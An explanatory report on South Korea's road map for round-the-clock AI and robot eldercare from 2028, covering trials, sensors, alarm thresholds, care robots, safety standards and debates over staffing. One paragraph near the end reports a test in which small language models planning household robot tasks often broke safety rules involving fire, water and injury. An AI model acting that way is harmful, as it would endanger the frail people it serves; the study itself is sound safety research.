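# South Korea's plan for round-the-clock eldercare with AI and robots from 2028

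## The care system and the plan of October 2026

The South Korean government plans to watch over older people day and night with sensors and artificial intelligence (AI), and to give care workers robots for heavy tasks. The Ministry of Health and Welfare presented the plan on 6 October 2026 at a Cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae-myung, OhmyNews reported. Its official title is the AI Transformation Road Map for Welfare and Care. Trials run in 2027, public care services begin to adopt the systems in 2028, and mobile robots are due in people's homes only after 2030.

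South Korea is ageing fast, and by October 2025 more than 20 percent of its people were 65 or older, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI to Lead Elderly Care in Super-Aged Society*. *Korea plans round-the-clock AI eldercare from 2028* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the ministry expects the supply of care workers to fall far short of demand and cites projections of a shortage of 990,000 by 2043. These care workers (*yoyang bohosa*) hold a state certificate and help older people with washing, eating, toileting and moving.

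### How South Korea organises eldercare

South Korea provides much of its public eldercare through long-term care insurance, a compulsory social insurance program that began in 2008. If assessors find that a person needs care, the program pays for it at home or in a facility. The rules give home care priority because most older people want to stay where they live.

Home care in South Korea is limited to three to four hours a day, normally in a single visit, according to *2026년 사회서비스와 돌봄* (황, 김 and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the state-funded Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs. This works for somebody who needs a bath and a cooked meal, but much less well for somebody who needs help reaching the toilet morning, afternoon and night. In 2026 the government raised the monthly ceiling for the two most severe grades of need to allow up to 40 visits a month, so people in those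 grades can have more than one visit on some days. People in the middle grades still get too few hours, especially those with dementia who wander, shout or become aggressive. According to 황 and colleagues, when severely frail people use up their ceiling, their families have to take over again.

Care facilities have staff in the building at all hours, but at night workers check only every two hours whether residents are safe, asleep and dry. A resident who needs changing soon after one check may have to wait for the next, according to 신, a reporter at the news agency Newspim.

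The customized care program for older adults, which began in 2020, is separate from the insurance and provides much lighter care. The government planned to expand it from 550,000 people in 2025 to 567,000 in 2026. Visits come once or twice a week and last 30 minutes to an hour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea turns to AI, robots to tackle looming care worker shortage*. That is at most two of the 168 hours in a week. The visitors are living-support workers (*saenghwal jiwonsa*), a different occupation from certified care workers. 황 and colleagues describe their work as mainly checking that people are well and safe, dealing with crises and helping with daily life.

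It makes sense for a ministry with sensors to try out to begin here, because a device can do part of a safety check but cannot give anyone a bath. *AI가 24시간 어르신 돌본다…NHN, 'AI 스마트홈' 공개* (한, 2026) quotes an employee of NHN, the internet company that leads the home trial, as saying that a support worker comes once a week and that AI talks with the older person and monitors their health and habits the rest of the time. The ministry cites a shortage of care workers, who do the washing and lifting, but the monitoring in the first homes mostly covers the time between visits by support workers.

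Since March 2026, a law on integrated care has required local governments to bring together medical, nursing and daily-living support for people who want to stay at home. It also allows local projects where the national programs fall short. Both the insurance and the customized care program follow standard national rules, which fit badly in counties that are losing population, where workers are scarce, clinics are few and travel distances are long. From 2026 the government pays long-term care staff in such shortage areas an extra 50,000 won a month. 황 and colleagues regard this as a short-term measure and want national rules that can be adapted to local conditions.

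### From 400 homes to wider use

To cover the hours between visits, the ministry proposes "smart homes", in which linked sensors, wearables and an AI speaker monitor the resident day and night. Software compares the readings with the person's usual routine and alerts staff when something looks wrong. The ministry also wants to reorganise care institutions into "smart facilities" that use sensors, central monitoring and care robots. In this part of the plan, "care robot" means a machine that helps staff to move residents or carry goods. The plan counts bed sensors and smart diapers separately.

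In 2027 the ministry will develop and test both models in 400 homes and 12 facilities. Half of the homes are in Seongnam, a large city just south of Seoul. The port city of Mokpo and the rural county of Yeongam, both in South Jeolla in the far south-west, have 100 each. The trial covers about one home for every 1,400 of the 567,000 people in the customized care program. A trial of this size can show whether the equipment works and how many alerts a support worker has to handle each week. It will probably record few grave emergencies, because these are rare in any one home.

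Sources differ on when the home trial starts. Hwang writes that the pilots begin in 2027, whereas Korea JoongAng Daily writes of testing "through next year". 한, who saw NHN's exhibit at a Seoul trade fair on the day of the Cabinet meeting, describes the trial in the 400 homes as already completed or in progress, and mentions a case in which a lack of movement led to a home visit and then a call to 119, the emergency number. Most likely, at least some homes received equipment during 2026, and the ministry will refine the model and judge the results in 2027.

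Expansion begins in 2028, but the ministry has not promised national coverage that year. If the trials go well, the smart home will enter existing public home-care services step by step, and the smart facility will go to national and municipal long-term care facilities, starting in depopulating areas. The ministry plans to extend the programme later to private facilities and people with disabilities, and it also wants to take the home service into welfare centres and day-care centres. 신 gives no dates for these later stages and no target number of homes or facilities.

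Starting in depopulating areas makes sense because care is already scarce there, and public facilities can probably adopt a new way of working at the ministry's direction more readily than private ones. However, the two care homes among the partners in the facility trial are in Seoul and Suwon, both big cities. Unless the twelve test sites also include homes in remote counties, the ministry will be taking a model tested near hospitals and technicians to areas that lack them nearby.

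Mobile robots come last. 이 (2026), in *AI로 24시간 공백 없는 돌봄 구축…스마트 기저귀·낙상센서로 이상 징후 감지*, dates them to after 2030 and describes machines that follow a resident around the home, keep them company, watch for danger and help manage their health. The list does not include washing, feeding or lifting. The home robot is closer to a mobile smart-home device than to a care worker, and the robots for heavy tasks are meant for care facilities.

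Research will begin before each stage. The welfare ministry and the Ministry of Science and ICT will jointly fund work on AI and connected sensors from 2027 to 2029, and on physical AI, which controls machines that act in the physical world, from 2028 to 2030. The research will use data from the smart homes and facilities, and the resulting products will be tested there. To pay for products that prove useful, the welfare ministry is considering adding them quickly to the list of assistive equipment that long-term care insurance helps people buy or rent, including them in the fees that facilities receive, or issuing vouchers.

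### Targets, rules and responsible bodies

The plan's best-known target concerns emergencies at home. At present, if a resident collapses and cannot reach the call button, staff may not find out until the resident has been motionless for up to six hours. The wait is already short for residents who can press the button. The ministry wants to cut the six hours to within one hour according to 신, or to about one hour according to 이 (2026) in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

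This target covers how soon the system detects trouble but not how long help takes to arrive, which may be the longer part of the delay in Yeongam. It also requires the software to judge on less evidence. Six hours without movement in the daytime is alarming, but one hour may be a nap, so the ministry wants to combine movement with health readings, daily habits and what the person says to the AI. If the combination works badly, faster detection will bring more false alarms.

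The other half of the road map deals with welfare offices. From 2027, generative AI is to recommend benefits to people who describe their situation in ordinary words. The plan also includes one-click applications by 2029 and automatic payment of universal benefits such as the child allowance. The ministry wants AI to handle more than half of routine paperwork by 2028. Within five years, it wants officials to spend 60 percent of their time in contact with the public, up from about 40 percent. By 2031, it hopes to find 70 percent of the people the welfare system overlooks and connect them with services, up from 58 percent.

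The ministry promises a legal basis and ethical guidelines for the use of AI in care. The guidelines will set out how far a human must supervise or step in, depending on how risky the system is, and when people can demand an explanation. From 2027, a personal data service will let users and their guardians see their welfare and care records in one place and consent to further uses. The ministry later wants to link the service to medical records. So far the ministry has only committed to writing the rules, and if 한 is right about the home trial's progress, the trial was under way before they existed.

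Four public bodies share the work:

- The Korea Social Security Information Service looks after data and the safety of the AI.
- The Central Social Service Agency brings the technology into care settings.
- The Korea Health Industry Development Institute supports research and the path to market.
- The Korea Human Resource Development Institute for Health and Welfare trains staff, including instructors who will teach others on site.

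A committee on AI innovation in welfare and care will oversee them, with members from government, business, research and the care field. Older people will get outreach lessons in using the services.

Health Minister Jeong Eun-kyeong said, in Hwang's translation, that "AI is not meant to replace people, but to serve as an assistant," and that it would take on simple, repetitive tasks and raise the value of care work. Korea JoongAng Daily described a push to "largely automate" eldercare. The road map is closer to the minister's version for bodily care, since people will still do the washing and feeding, but the newspaper's description is fair for monitoring. 세계일보's *AI가 그린 미래 복지… 24시간 건강 살피고 로봇이 돌봄케어* describes smart diapers and fall sensors replacing the two-hourly night rounds. A facility could then give its night staff more time with residents, or it could roster fewer of them. The minister's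 assurance covers only the intention, and only staffing rules could settle which of the two happens.

### How the road map came about

In January 2025, months before President Lee took office, the state's committee on low birth rate and population ageing had already listed care technology among the ways to strengthen care in the community, according to 황 and colleagues.

Until then, ministries had mostly tried phone calls. From October 2023, the interior ministry spent about a year testing AI calls with the internet company Naver and the telecoms company SKT to check on older people living alone and others at risk. In May 2024, the welfare ministry began using AI for first interviews with people who might be in difficulty. 비즈한국's *AI Welfare and Care Innovation Task Force Launches* reports that people answer such calls less often than ordinary ones, and that many find it a burden to talk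 to a machine about money or illness. A sensor in the home avoids the problem of unanswered calls.

In August 2025 the welfare ministry set up a task force on AI in welfare and care under its first vice minister. Its four teams covered overall planning, welfare administration and data, care technology, and public debate. The task force promised a road map in the first half of 2026. As part of the public debate, the ministry and the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs (한국보건사회연구원) scheduled a public forum for 26 September 2025, according to the institute's press release, *인공지능 시대, 사회보장의 미래를 논하다* (2025).

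The plan's outline was in place by mid-October 2025, when The Asia Business Daily described smart homes on a single platform, sensors instead of night patrols, robots to help with toileting, bathing and turning patients, and care records that staff would dictate. The home equipment then included cameras, but the kit that 한 lists a year later has none, only detectors for fire, gas, doors and activity, with radar as an option. The Asia Business Daily also presented the plan more openly as industrial policy, calling care technology a "new growth engine" for the economy. It anticipated AI that could "replace care staff" around the clock, a phrase the minister explicitly ruled out in October 2026.

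The welfare and science ministries published a joint strategy for care technology on 16 April 2026. *AI·IoT 기반 24시간 돌봄 서비스 체계 구축한다* reports that the strategy gave priority first to products based on AI and connected sensors that could be in use within three years, then to physical AI. The road map kept this order. The ministries again promised to publish the road map by the middle of the year, after expert discussions and public hearings, but it came about three months late.

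Five months before the Cabinet heard of the road map, the welfare ministry had picked the firms that would test its main ideas. The ministry called for bids on 26 March under AX Sprint, a scheme that quickly puts AI products into use when they are close to market (정, *NHN·카카오헬스케어, 복지부 'AI 스마트홈 돌봄' 사업 컨소시엄 구성*). Ten consortia competed for the smart homes and eight for the smart facilities. On 6 May the ministry chose a group under NHN for the homes and one under the company People & Technology for the facilities (신, *복지부, 돌봄 공백 해소…AI·IoT 스마트홈 시설 컨소시엄 선정*).

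NHN's consortium has twelve members. NHN builds the data platform and the conversational AI. Its subsidiary NHN Waplat already runs a smartphone-based care service for local governments, the security firm SK Shieldus shares responsibility for monitoring and devices, and Kakao Healthcare is one of four partners on the health side. The bid included testing in both a city and the countryside, so that the model would work in either. 송 writes in *NHN, 보건복지부 AI 기반 '스마트홈' 구축 주관기관 선정* that Kyung Hee University's AgeTech research institute will measure the effects and the Korean AI association will assess how reliable the AI is. Both belong to the consortium, so unless the ministry commissions another evaluation, the evidence for expanding in 2028 will come from a group with a stake in the result. In May the consortium was aiming for nationwide spread by 2027, a year before expansion starts under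 the ministry's road map.

The main development since October has been the 2027 budget. The government had proposed raising spending on the road map from 25.6 billion won in 2026 to 69.1 billion in 2027. On 2 December the National Assembly passed a budget of about 825 trillion won, and the largest additions in welfare went to child allowances, birth grants, jobs for older people and the basic pension, according to 이데일리's *내년 보건복지 예산 290조 돌파…아동·노인 지원 확대* (2026). *복지부, 153조3397억…아동수당 소급·지역의료 강화 '증액'* (신, 2026) reports that the welfare ministry's own share was 153.3 trillion won. The 69.1 billion figure predates the vote, so it is safest to treat it as the government's request until the ministry publishes its final allocations.

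## How the sensors, speakers and care robots work

Much of the smart home's equipment is already in older people's homes through the welfare ministry's emergency safety service, which serves older people who live alone and people with disabilities. According to the ministry's 2026 manual, a home gets a gateway, a call button, and sensors for activity, fire and the front door. The newest generation of equipment adds a wearable. In Seongnam, which has half of the trial homes, 5,863 people use the service. An alarm there reaches 119, the person's guardian and the city's 16 emergency staff at the same time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seongnam City Earns 'A Grade' in Emergency Safety Reassurance Service*.

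The smart-home trial adds to this equipment and joins up its data.

### From the sensor to the person at the door

A typical activity sensor detects body heat moving across a room. It does not show who moved or how, and it gives the same reading for someone asleep in a chair as for someone unconscious on the floor. Smoke and gas are easier to interpret because they mean danger in any home at any hour, so the existing service reports a fire to 119 automatically. When the activity sensor has recorded nothing for a long time, staff check on the person, visit if necessary, and call 119 or the police if they suspect an emergency.

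The gateway is a small box that collects the signals and sends them to a central system. A lack of signals could mean that the gateway has lost power or its connection, or that the resident has died. The manual requires local centres to report each month which homes have shown no activity or sent no data for at least five days.

NHN's version adds smart lights and plugs, which can show whether somebody has used a lamp or kettle. Depending on the resident, it can also include a smartwatch, blood pressure monitor, glucose meter, scales and radar sensor, as 한 reports. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. It can detect the small movements of a breathing chest, so it can distinguish a sleeper from an empty bed without taking a picture. A watch can measure the pulse and detect a hard impact, but only if the resident wears it and keeps it charged.

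The road map describes an AI speaker, but NHN runs its conversations on a smartphone. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to regularly ask users about seven risk factors, including mood, health and sleep, according to DigitalToday. The AI appears on the screen as a female care aide in her fifties. The phone also works as a sensor: any small movement counts as a sign that the owner is well, and holding a finger on the rear camera for 15 seconds gives a heart reading, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NHN's Senior Care Subsidiary*. The movement check depends on people carrying their phones, since a phone left charging all morning can't show whether its owner is well.

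All of this goes to NHN's platform, which has to put data as different as a glucose reading, an open door and a remark about sleeping badly into a common form. DigitalToday reports that different organisations currently manage the safety data and the health data. Hwang Sun-young, the head of NHN Waplat, told The Asia Business Daily in April 2026 that the lack of data standards was the biggest problem. Two months later, an industry forum was still discussing whether to set up a group on standards for home health devices, according to 류 (2026), in *AI홈 표준화, 에너지 이어 헬스케어로 확장…홈헬스케어 PG 만든다*. NHN is building its platform before the standards exist, so if a county later wants another supplier's sensors, they may not work with it.

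If the software detects a problem, it alerts a support worker or guardian, and someone may then have to go to the home. The security firm SK Shieldus runs a round-the-clock control centre, sends out its own staff and handles the link to the 119 emergency service, according to 박 in *AI·IoT로 어르신 디지털 돌봄 확대*. Security guards can find a person on the floor and call an ambulance, but they don't provide medical treatment or help with washing.

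In the existing service, emergency staff work weekday hours, and a central monitoring centre takes the first call at night and on holidays. If the trial finds that the smart homes get help faster at night, that may be due as much to the firm's guards and patrol cars as to the AI.

### What NHN has published

NHN has published much less about how well its system works than about its equipment and partners. The company reports that 98 percent of participants used its app in an earlier pilot at ten sites, where the average age was 77.2. It also reports that the share of AI conversations that people finished more than doubled, but does not give the starting figure. These results suggest that older people will use a phone app, but they do not measure whether the system finds people in trouble.

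The only public evidence of how well the system detects emergencies in the 400 homes is the one case that ended in a 119 call. NHN's announcements don't give the detection rate, the false alarm rate, the average time from alert to arrival or the rule that turns readings into an alert. Healthmax, one of the partners, supplies devices that measure more than 34 types of data, according to DigitalToday, but the companies have not explained how much weight each type carries. People receiving care have little way to check the AI's performance themselves, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's AI care rollout leaves accountability for missed crises unresolved*. A public centre that would monitor errors is due in 2028, the year expansion begins.

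### A fixed limit and a learned routine

The current fixed six-hour limit is easy to explain and is the same for every home, but it doesn't account for what is normal for each person.

A learned routine is based on the resident's own habits. In an example with invented numbers, a resident usually enters the bathroom at 7:10, with a standard deviation (a measure of day-to-day variation) of 25 minutes. If there has been no movement by 8:00, the resident is 50 minutes, or two standard deviations, later than usual. If the times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the resident will be at least this late on about 2.3 percent of healthy mornings, so an alert set for 8:00 would cause about eight false alarms a year.

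The operator could wait longer. But suppose the resident sometimes has an infection and then gets up at 8:10 on average, with the same spread. A later alarm misses more of these mornings:

| Alarm if no movement by | Standard deviations late | False alarms per year | Ill mornings that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:35 | 1 | 58 | 92% |
| 8:00 | 2 | 8 | 66% |
| 8:25 | 3 | 0.5 | 27% |

The best threshold depends on what the operator wants to detect. For illness, 8:25 is a poor choice because it misses almost three in four mornings when the resident is ill. If a resident has collapsed and will not get up, any threshold will eventually set off the alarm. In that case, moving the threshold from 8:00 to 8:25 delays the alarm by 25 minutes and removes 94 percent of the false alarms.

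Each of Seongnam's 16 emergency staff covers about 366 users. If the 8:00 threshold were used in every home and caused eight false alarms per home a year, each staff member would get about eight false alarms every morning from this rule alone.

One rule is also not enough. If the same resident falls on the way to the toilet at 2:00 a.m., the bathroom rule raises the alarm only at 8:00, six hours later, which is no better than the fixed limit. To find the fall within the ministry's one-hour target, the software needs another rule, such as one that raises an alarm if the resident isn't back in bed within the usual ten minutes. But every added rule brings its own false alarms. With ten independent rules, each wrong on 2.3 percent of days, a healthy resident would set off at least one alarm on about one day in five.

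To reduce false alarms, the ministry plans to combine the signals before alerting anybody. This helps only if the signals carry different information. When a resident sleeps in, the bathroom, kettle and phone all go unused, so three sensors wrongly suggest a problem. Radar that detects steady breathing is more useful in this case, and so is a phone call from the AI. Answering the call clears up the false alarm, but a resident who doesn't answer may be in trouble or may be hard of hearing. The existing service gives applicants up to 15 of 100 priority points for poor hearing, so voice checks will fail most often for people the service prioritizes.

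Learned routines have other weaknesses. The software has no past routine to compare a new user's day with. If the alarm threshold is two standard deviations, someone whose bathroom time has a standard deviation of 90 minutes would have to be three hours late to trigger it, so people with irregular days, including many with dementia, get slower alarms. If the software keeps updating the routine, it can also miss a slow decline, because a resident who gets up two minutes later every week never counts as unusually late. Trials are needed to show whether such systems find emergencies sooner in practice.

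### A care facility at night

Care facilities, unlike homes, have staff in the building, but the staff do not know which room to go to. If they make rounds every two hours and a resident is equally likely to wet a diaper at any time, the average wait is an hour. Opening doors to check also wakes some residents who are dry.

In the smart facility, a sensor in the diaper detects moisture and sends an alert. A sensor under the mattress or a radar unit on the wall detects breathing, movement and attempts to leave the bed. A central screen shows all the rooms, so a worker can go to the room with the alert. People & Technology, which is leading the facility trial, has a background in smart-hospital platforms, a similar business, according to 이데일리.

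A Tokyo facility for people with physical disabilities installed a system like this in fiscal year 2020. For its 50 residents, it bought 24 bed sensors that measure heart rate and detect when someone gets up, three cameras, and nine devices that send an alert if someone stays in the toilet too long, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's summary of the project. Three stations gathered the alerts, and staff could check them on smartphones. The facility wanted fewer night rounds, partly to avoid waking residents. It also needed 45 wired network connections and 11 wireless access points, more than the number of sensors, cameras and toilet alerts combined. An old building in a county that is losing population may need similar network work before it can use smart diapers.

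A bed sensor can raise the alarm when a resident sits up or only when the resident leaves the bed. On an illustrative floor of 30 residents who each sit up six times and get out of bed twice during a ten-hour night, an alarm at sitting up would go off about every three minutes, and an alarm at leaving the bed every ten. The later alarm interrupts staff much less often, but a worker at the far end of the corridor will probably arrive too late to prevent a fall. A sensible facility would use the early alarm only for residents who are likely to fall.

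Similar devices are on trial in Seoul. In 2026 the Seoul Welfare Foundation gave six nursing homes about seven million won each for new technology, according to AsiaNews' *Robots and AI in S Korean nursing homes to address care crisis* (2026). One home is using radar to look for movements that tend to come before a fall, and another is testing bowel sensors that alert staff only when a resident needs changing. 황 (2026) reports in *SK인텔릭스, AI 로봇 '나무엑스' 요양시설 도입 추진* that SK Intellix and three partners agreed in November to test a mobile robot that sends fall alerts and records its patrols automatically. The robot might relieve staff of some monitoring and paperwork, but they would still have to lift residents who fall.

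### What counts as a care robot

Most people would call the patrol robot a care robot, but the official Korean use of the term is much wider. 송원경, who heads research on assistive technology at the National Rehabilitation Center, defines care robots in *돌봄 혁신의 열쇠, 돌봄로봇* (2025) as robots or devices that help the person giving care. The centre, the state body that leads much of the development, sorts them into nine fields: toileting, eating, communication, transfer, pressure sores, moving around, bathing, monitoring and support for muscle strength.

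A stricter definition requires a robot to sense, decide and act. This includes a bed that turns a patient in response to pressure readings, but not a hoist that rises when a worker presses a button. It also excludes bed and fall sensors because they only send a signal, although the Korean list includes monitoring and Japanese statistics count such sensors. A facility said to "use care robots" may therefore have anything from a mattress sensor to a machine that lifts people.

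### The robots by task

Nursing home workers rated moving residents as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100, in a Kyung Hee University survey of 115 workers, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). Ordinary electric lifts, which have been on sale for decades, only raise and lower the resident. The worker still has to roll the resident to one side, slide a fabric sling underneath, hook it to the lift, steer the lift to the wheelchair and take the sling out again. An exoskeleton, a powered frame that the worker wears, takes some of the load off the back, but the worker still does every step. Some of the Seoul homes are testing both.

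Korean developers are trying to eliminate the sling. Their machines slide the person horizontally, which should lower the risk of a fall and let one worker do the job, 송원경 writes. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* reports that the company Neable showed a sliding system for cramped rooms at a forum in Seoul in September 2026. The National Rehabilitation Center plans more field tests of the machines shown there. A worker would still have to position the resident and watch their arms, legs and tubes.

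Daegu Catholic University Medical Center has developed a small indoor robot that supports a person walking to the bathroom and crosses steps of up to 100 millimetres. Researchers at Pohang University of Science and Technology have made a soft garment with artificial muscle fibres that assists the wearer's movement. Both are at the demonstration stage. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are developing a robot with handlebars that follows a person around, bears their full weight if necessary and catches them if they fall. If it worked reliably, an older person could go to the toilet alone at night, when no worker is in the home. For now, a worker will probably stay close by when someone uses the Korean prototypes.

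Bathing machines spray water, but a worker still undresses the person, moves them in and out, washes what the spray does not reach and dries them. Getting into the bath is often the hardest part, so a bathing machine solves only part of the problem without a good machine for moving the person. The company Daewon Inmul showed a shower chair that converts into a capsule for bedridden patients. The National Rehabilitation Center has a bathing robot with an automatic shower and mist, which it tests in a purpose-built bathroom.

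A smart diaper alerts the care worker, while an automatic toileting device removes the waste by suction through a diaper-like pad or a urine cup. The device then analyses when and how much the person excretes. In September, Hijera Networks showed one that can also predict severe urinary disorders, according to The Korea Times. The worker still fits the device, empties it and checks the person's skin.

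A feeding robot moves a spoon from the plate to the mouth. The Korea Daily reports that NT Robot has a portable unit for people who cannot use their arms well, and that researchers at Cornell University tested a feeding robot in a home for a month. Somebody has to prepare the food, set up the machine and stay near enough to help if the person chokes. The main benefit may be that people can eat at their own speed.

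Motorised beds that turn people look closest to routine use. People who lie still for long periods develop pressure sores, so care workers turn them several times a day and night. The beds shift the body by tilting parts of the mattress. Some of the six Seoul homes are installing them, and a grant of seven million won pays only for finished products. The worker still checks the skin and corrects the position of a heel or an elbow. A quieter model from the September forum is due for further testing.

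Carrying goods is technically the easiest task, because a bump does little harm to a tray. Wheeled delivery robots are on sale, and restaurants and hospitals use them. They can bring linen to the bedroom door, where a worker takes over.

Companion devices are also on sale. The Korean doll Hyodol talks with its owner and has practical functions. 남일성, a professor writing in a Seoul Welfare Foundation magazine, warns planners not to use such robots as a reason to cut visits. Staff also have to teach people repeatedly how to use them.

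A single machine that could do all of this would be more useful than eight that each do one thing, and humanoids are the obvious candidate. Researchers at Waseda University in Japan are working on one that turns and dresses people. The US company 1X planned to launch its household humanoid Neo at the end of 2026 for 20,000 dollars, or 499 dollars a month, according to *AI 로봇 ‘특이점’의 서막… 진짜 시험대는 안방이다* (곽 and 장, 2026). Neo weighs 30 kilograms and can lift up to 68, but that does not make it suitable for care work. If it held a 60-kilogram person in its arms, it would tend to tip over because most of the combined weight would be in front of its feet.

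### Why touching people is harder

Care robots have to touch people, while factory robots can work behind a fence and stop when somebody comes near. Kim Ik-jae, who heads AI and robot research at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, says in Báo Mới's *Thúc đẩy ứng dụng AI chăm sóc người cao tuổi* that care robots therefore need stricter safety standards than industrial ones. He says they must control force and pressure, and keep supporting the person safely if the power or a sensor fails.

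Whether a force hurts depends partly on the area it is spread over. Fifty newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag of rice, rarely hurts when spread over a padded surface the size of a hand. Through a hard edge of one square centimetre, the same force produces a hundred times the pressure. Older people's skin and bones are easily injured, the skin by tearing and the bones by breaking, so a designer needs wide, soft contact surfaces as well as a limit on motor force.

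The machine also has to measure what it is doing. One method compares how hard the motor is working with how hard it should work for the planned movement. If it is working harder than expected, the arm has probably hit something. The furniture company Robotom uses this method in its moving beds and says it detects even slight collisions, according to ZDNet Korea's *로보톰, 주거용 로봇 안전기술 개발*. The Korea Institute of Machinery and Materials is instead covering its humanoid Kairos with small touch sensors that distinguish 1,024 levels of pressure. The sensors can register contact anywhere on the body, including places the robot's cameras do not cover.

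Engineers have to work out the safe response for each stage of each task a care robot does, because stopping is not always safe. A robot that does eight tasks needs many such responses. A factory arm that loses power can brake and wait. A lift that loses power with a resident in the air must hold the load, so it needs spring-closed brakes that only open with electricity, and a manual release that lets a worker lower the resident by hand. A feeding robot should instead move away from the resident's mouth.

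Several standards apply, depending on the machine. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots that are not medical devices, including those that physically assist or carry people. ISO 10535 covers hoists for moving people. IEC 60601-1 covers electrical medical equipment and requires it to stay safe after a single fault. ISO/TS 15066 gives limits on contact force and pressure for industrial robots that work beside people, but those limits are based on pain tests with healthy adults and may be too high for a frail 85-year-old.

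Standards have not kept up with the robots. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most deal with physical safety and far fewer with cybersecurity or standards. The agenda for the September forum in Korea included evaluating and standardising care robots, according to 전자신문's *일상으로 들어오는 돌봄로봇* (2026).

A robot controlled by physical AI can stay within its force limits and still carry out a bad plan. In 2026, Korean researchers published a test in which AI models plan household tasks and fail if they break a single safety rule. The hazards include fire, overflowing water and injury to people. Language models small enough to run inside a robot rarely passed, even with explicit safety instructions, according to ZDNet Korea's *피지컬 AI 로봇, 단 한 번 실수해도 아웃*. Larger models can run on a remote server, but the robot then also needs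 a safe response when the connection drops.

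## The main positions on the plan

Most critics of the road map argue about what the country should do first and what must be in place before machines monitor frail people or lift them out of bed. They do not want the ministry to drop the road map.

### The ministry: machines for routine work, people for personal care

Someone who gets one three-hour visit a day has no care worker for the other 21 hours. The ministry's argument is that no realistic amount of recruiting would cover those hours, but a sensor can operate throughout them. The ministry was already reasoning this way a year before the road map, when The Asia Business Daily reported that staff alone could not meet the growing demand.

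Another argument for the plan is the workers' own health. At long-term care facilities, 63 percent of workers are 60 or older, and 62 percent of care workers report pain in their muscles or joints, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. A robot can therefore be useful even if it replaces nobody. If it does the heaviest lifting and a 63-year-old with a bad back stays three years longer, the facility keeps an experienced worker it would have struggled to replace.

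Sensors could also reduce the time that workers spend on routine checks. Suppose a night worker checks on 30 residents every two hours during a ten-hour night, and each check takes a minute. The rounds take two and a half hours in total. With sensors, the worker could spend much of that time with residents who are awake and frightened, or who need changing. The ministry accepts that buying devices one by one will not achieve this. 신 reports in *복지부, AI로 5년 뒤 복지사각지대 발굴률 70%로…위기상황 감지 '1시간' 목표* that it wants to redesign how a facility works as a whole. Chores such as stock-keeping and expense forms are to go digital too, according to 오마이뉴스's *홀몸 어르신 24시간 살피고, '원클릭' 복지 신청... AI 돌봄 시대 연다*.

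Some families would welcome the help. Kim Myeong-ja, 81, has looked after her husband since he became bedridden last year, and told Korea JoongAng Daily that it would be easier if "someone" could lend a hand. The writer 변한다 (a pen name), who holds a care worker's certificate, met a woman who had hurt her back caring for a husband who could barely walk and eventually had to put him in a long-term care hospital. The woman says in 변한다's *사람 사는 것 같아* that she would have kept him at home if he had at least been able to get to the toilet.

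These women make the best case for robots in the home, but the road map offers them little, because the ministry intends care facilities to use the machines that could get a man to the toilet.

The minister's promise that AI will assist people and not replace them will also get harder to keep as the machines improve. In *Discourses on Care Technologies for the Elderly and People with Disabilities*, Nam (2026) sees the AI shown at the CES 2025 trade fair as a sign that AI can already replace humans in certain domains.

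### KDI: better jobs, foreign workers and robots together

The shortage of 990,000 care workers that the ministry cites comes from projections by the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state-funded economic think tank, and the Bank of Korea. KDI draws a broader conclusion from the shortage than the ministry does. In *Eldercare workforce*, Kwon (2026) argues that better jobs are essential but that incentives for Korean workers alone will not close the gap. Kwon says Korea should also change its visa rules to bring in foreign care workers and use robots to raise the productivity of everyone in the sector.

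The argument for the plan is that South Korea will have too few care workers. Care facilities and home-care agencies mostly employ women in their fifties and sixties, and the Korea Development Institute expects the number of care workers to start falling in the mid-2030s while demand is still rising. Higher pay would help, but other employers will be competing for the same shrinking workforce.

Robots would not be enough on their own either. Song Yun-a of the Korea Insurance Research Institute expects the number of care recipients per care worker to rise from between 1.5 and 1.9 in 2023 to 3.7 in 2043 (홍, 2026, *신기술·인센티브로 돌봄 인력 부족 대응해야*). Without extra staff, machines would have to let each worker look after about twice as many people as today, with no loss of quality.

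Kwon also criticizes existing policy, telling The Asia Business Daily for *KDI Focus, April Issue* that the pilot program for international students lures them into low-skilled jobs by offering residency. Kwon would select people who want to do eldercare from the outset, train them, and then give them a visa for that occupation under a quota. Kwon adds that Korea cannot attract enough of its own workers or keep foreign ones without better wages, and that the public has to accept paying more for better services.

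KDI and the ministry both want robots, but for different reasons. KDI wants higher productivity, meaning that each worker cares for more people. The ministry promises that workers will have more time for each person. A facility can divide the hours it saves between these goals, but each hour can go to only one of them.

### Unions and labour researchers: pay and conditions first

Nearly 2.3 million people in South Korea with a care worker's certificate do not work in the field, according to the care workers' union in the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU), one of the country's two big union federations. In The Straits Times' *Who will care for South Korea's elderly?*, the union's head, Jeon Hyun-wook, attributes this to pay close to the minimum wage, the lack of a pay scale that rewards experience, and night shifts and overtime that are hard to avoid. Lee Kyu-yong of the Korea Labor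 Institute, a state-funded research body, agrees that wages and conditions keep qualified people away, and says that improving them "should come first".

Both were talking about recruiting foreign workers, and neither spoke against robots. Their reasoning applies only partly to new technology. Lee warns that new foreign staff need time to learn the language and the work, which adds to their colleagues' load unless there is extra staffing. A facility that installs new equipment has the same problem for the first few months, because staff have to learn the system while still caring for residents. But low wages are less of an obstacle to installing bed sensors than to recruiting people, who can leave for better-paid jobs.

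The government's new five-year population plan includes an idea for training 100,000 young care professionals to work with AI, robots and assistive equipment. Cho Hyuk-jin, a labour researcher also at the Korea Labor Institute, doubts that it will work. Cho says in 세계일보's *돌봄 인력난 대책, 외국인→청년?* that adding AI will not make care work attractive while the jobs remain as they are. Young people who can handle AI could choose other industries that pay better and carry more respect. This seems right, and training could even make these workers harder to keep, because it gives them skills that other employers want. The committee's vice chair, Kim Jin-oh, admitted that care workers' pay is poor but had no agreed remedy to announce, and the plan does not specify the form of employment.

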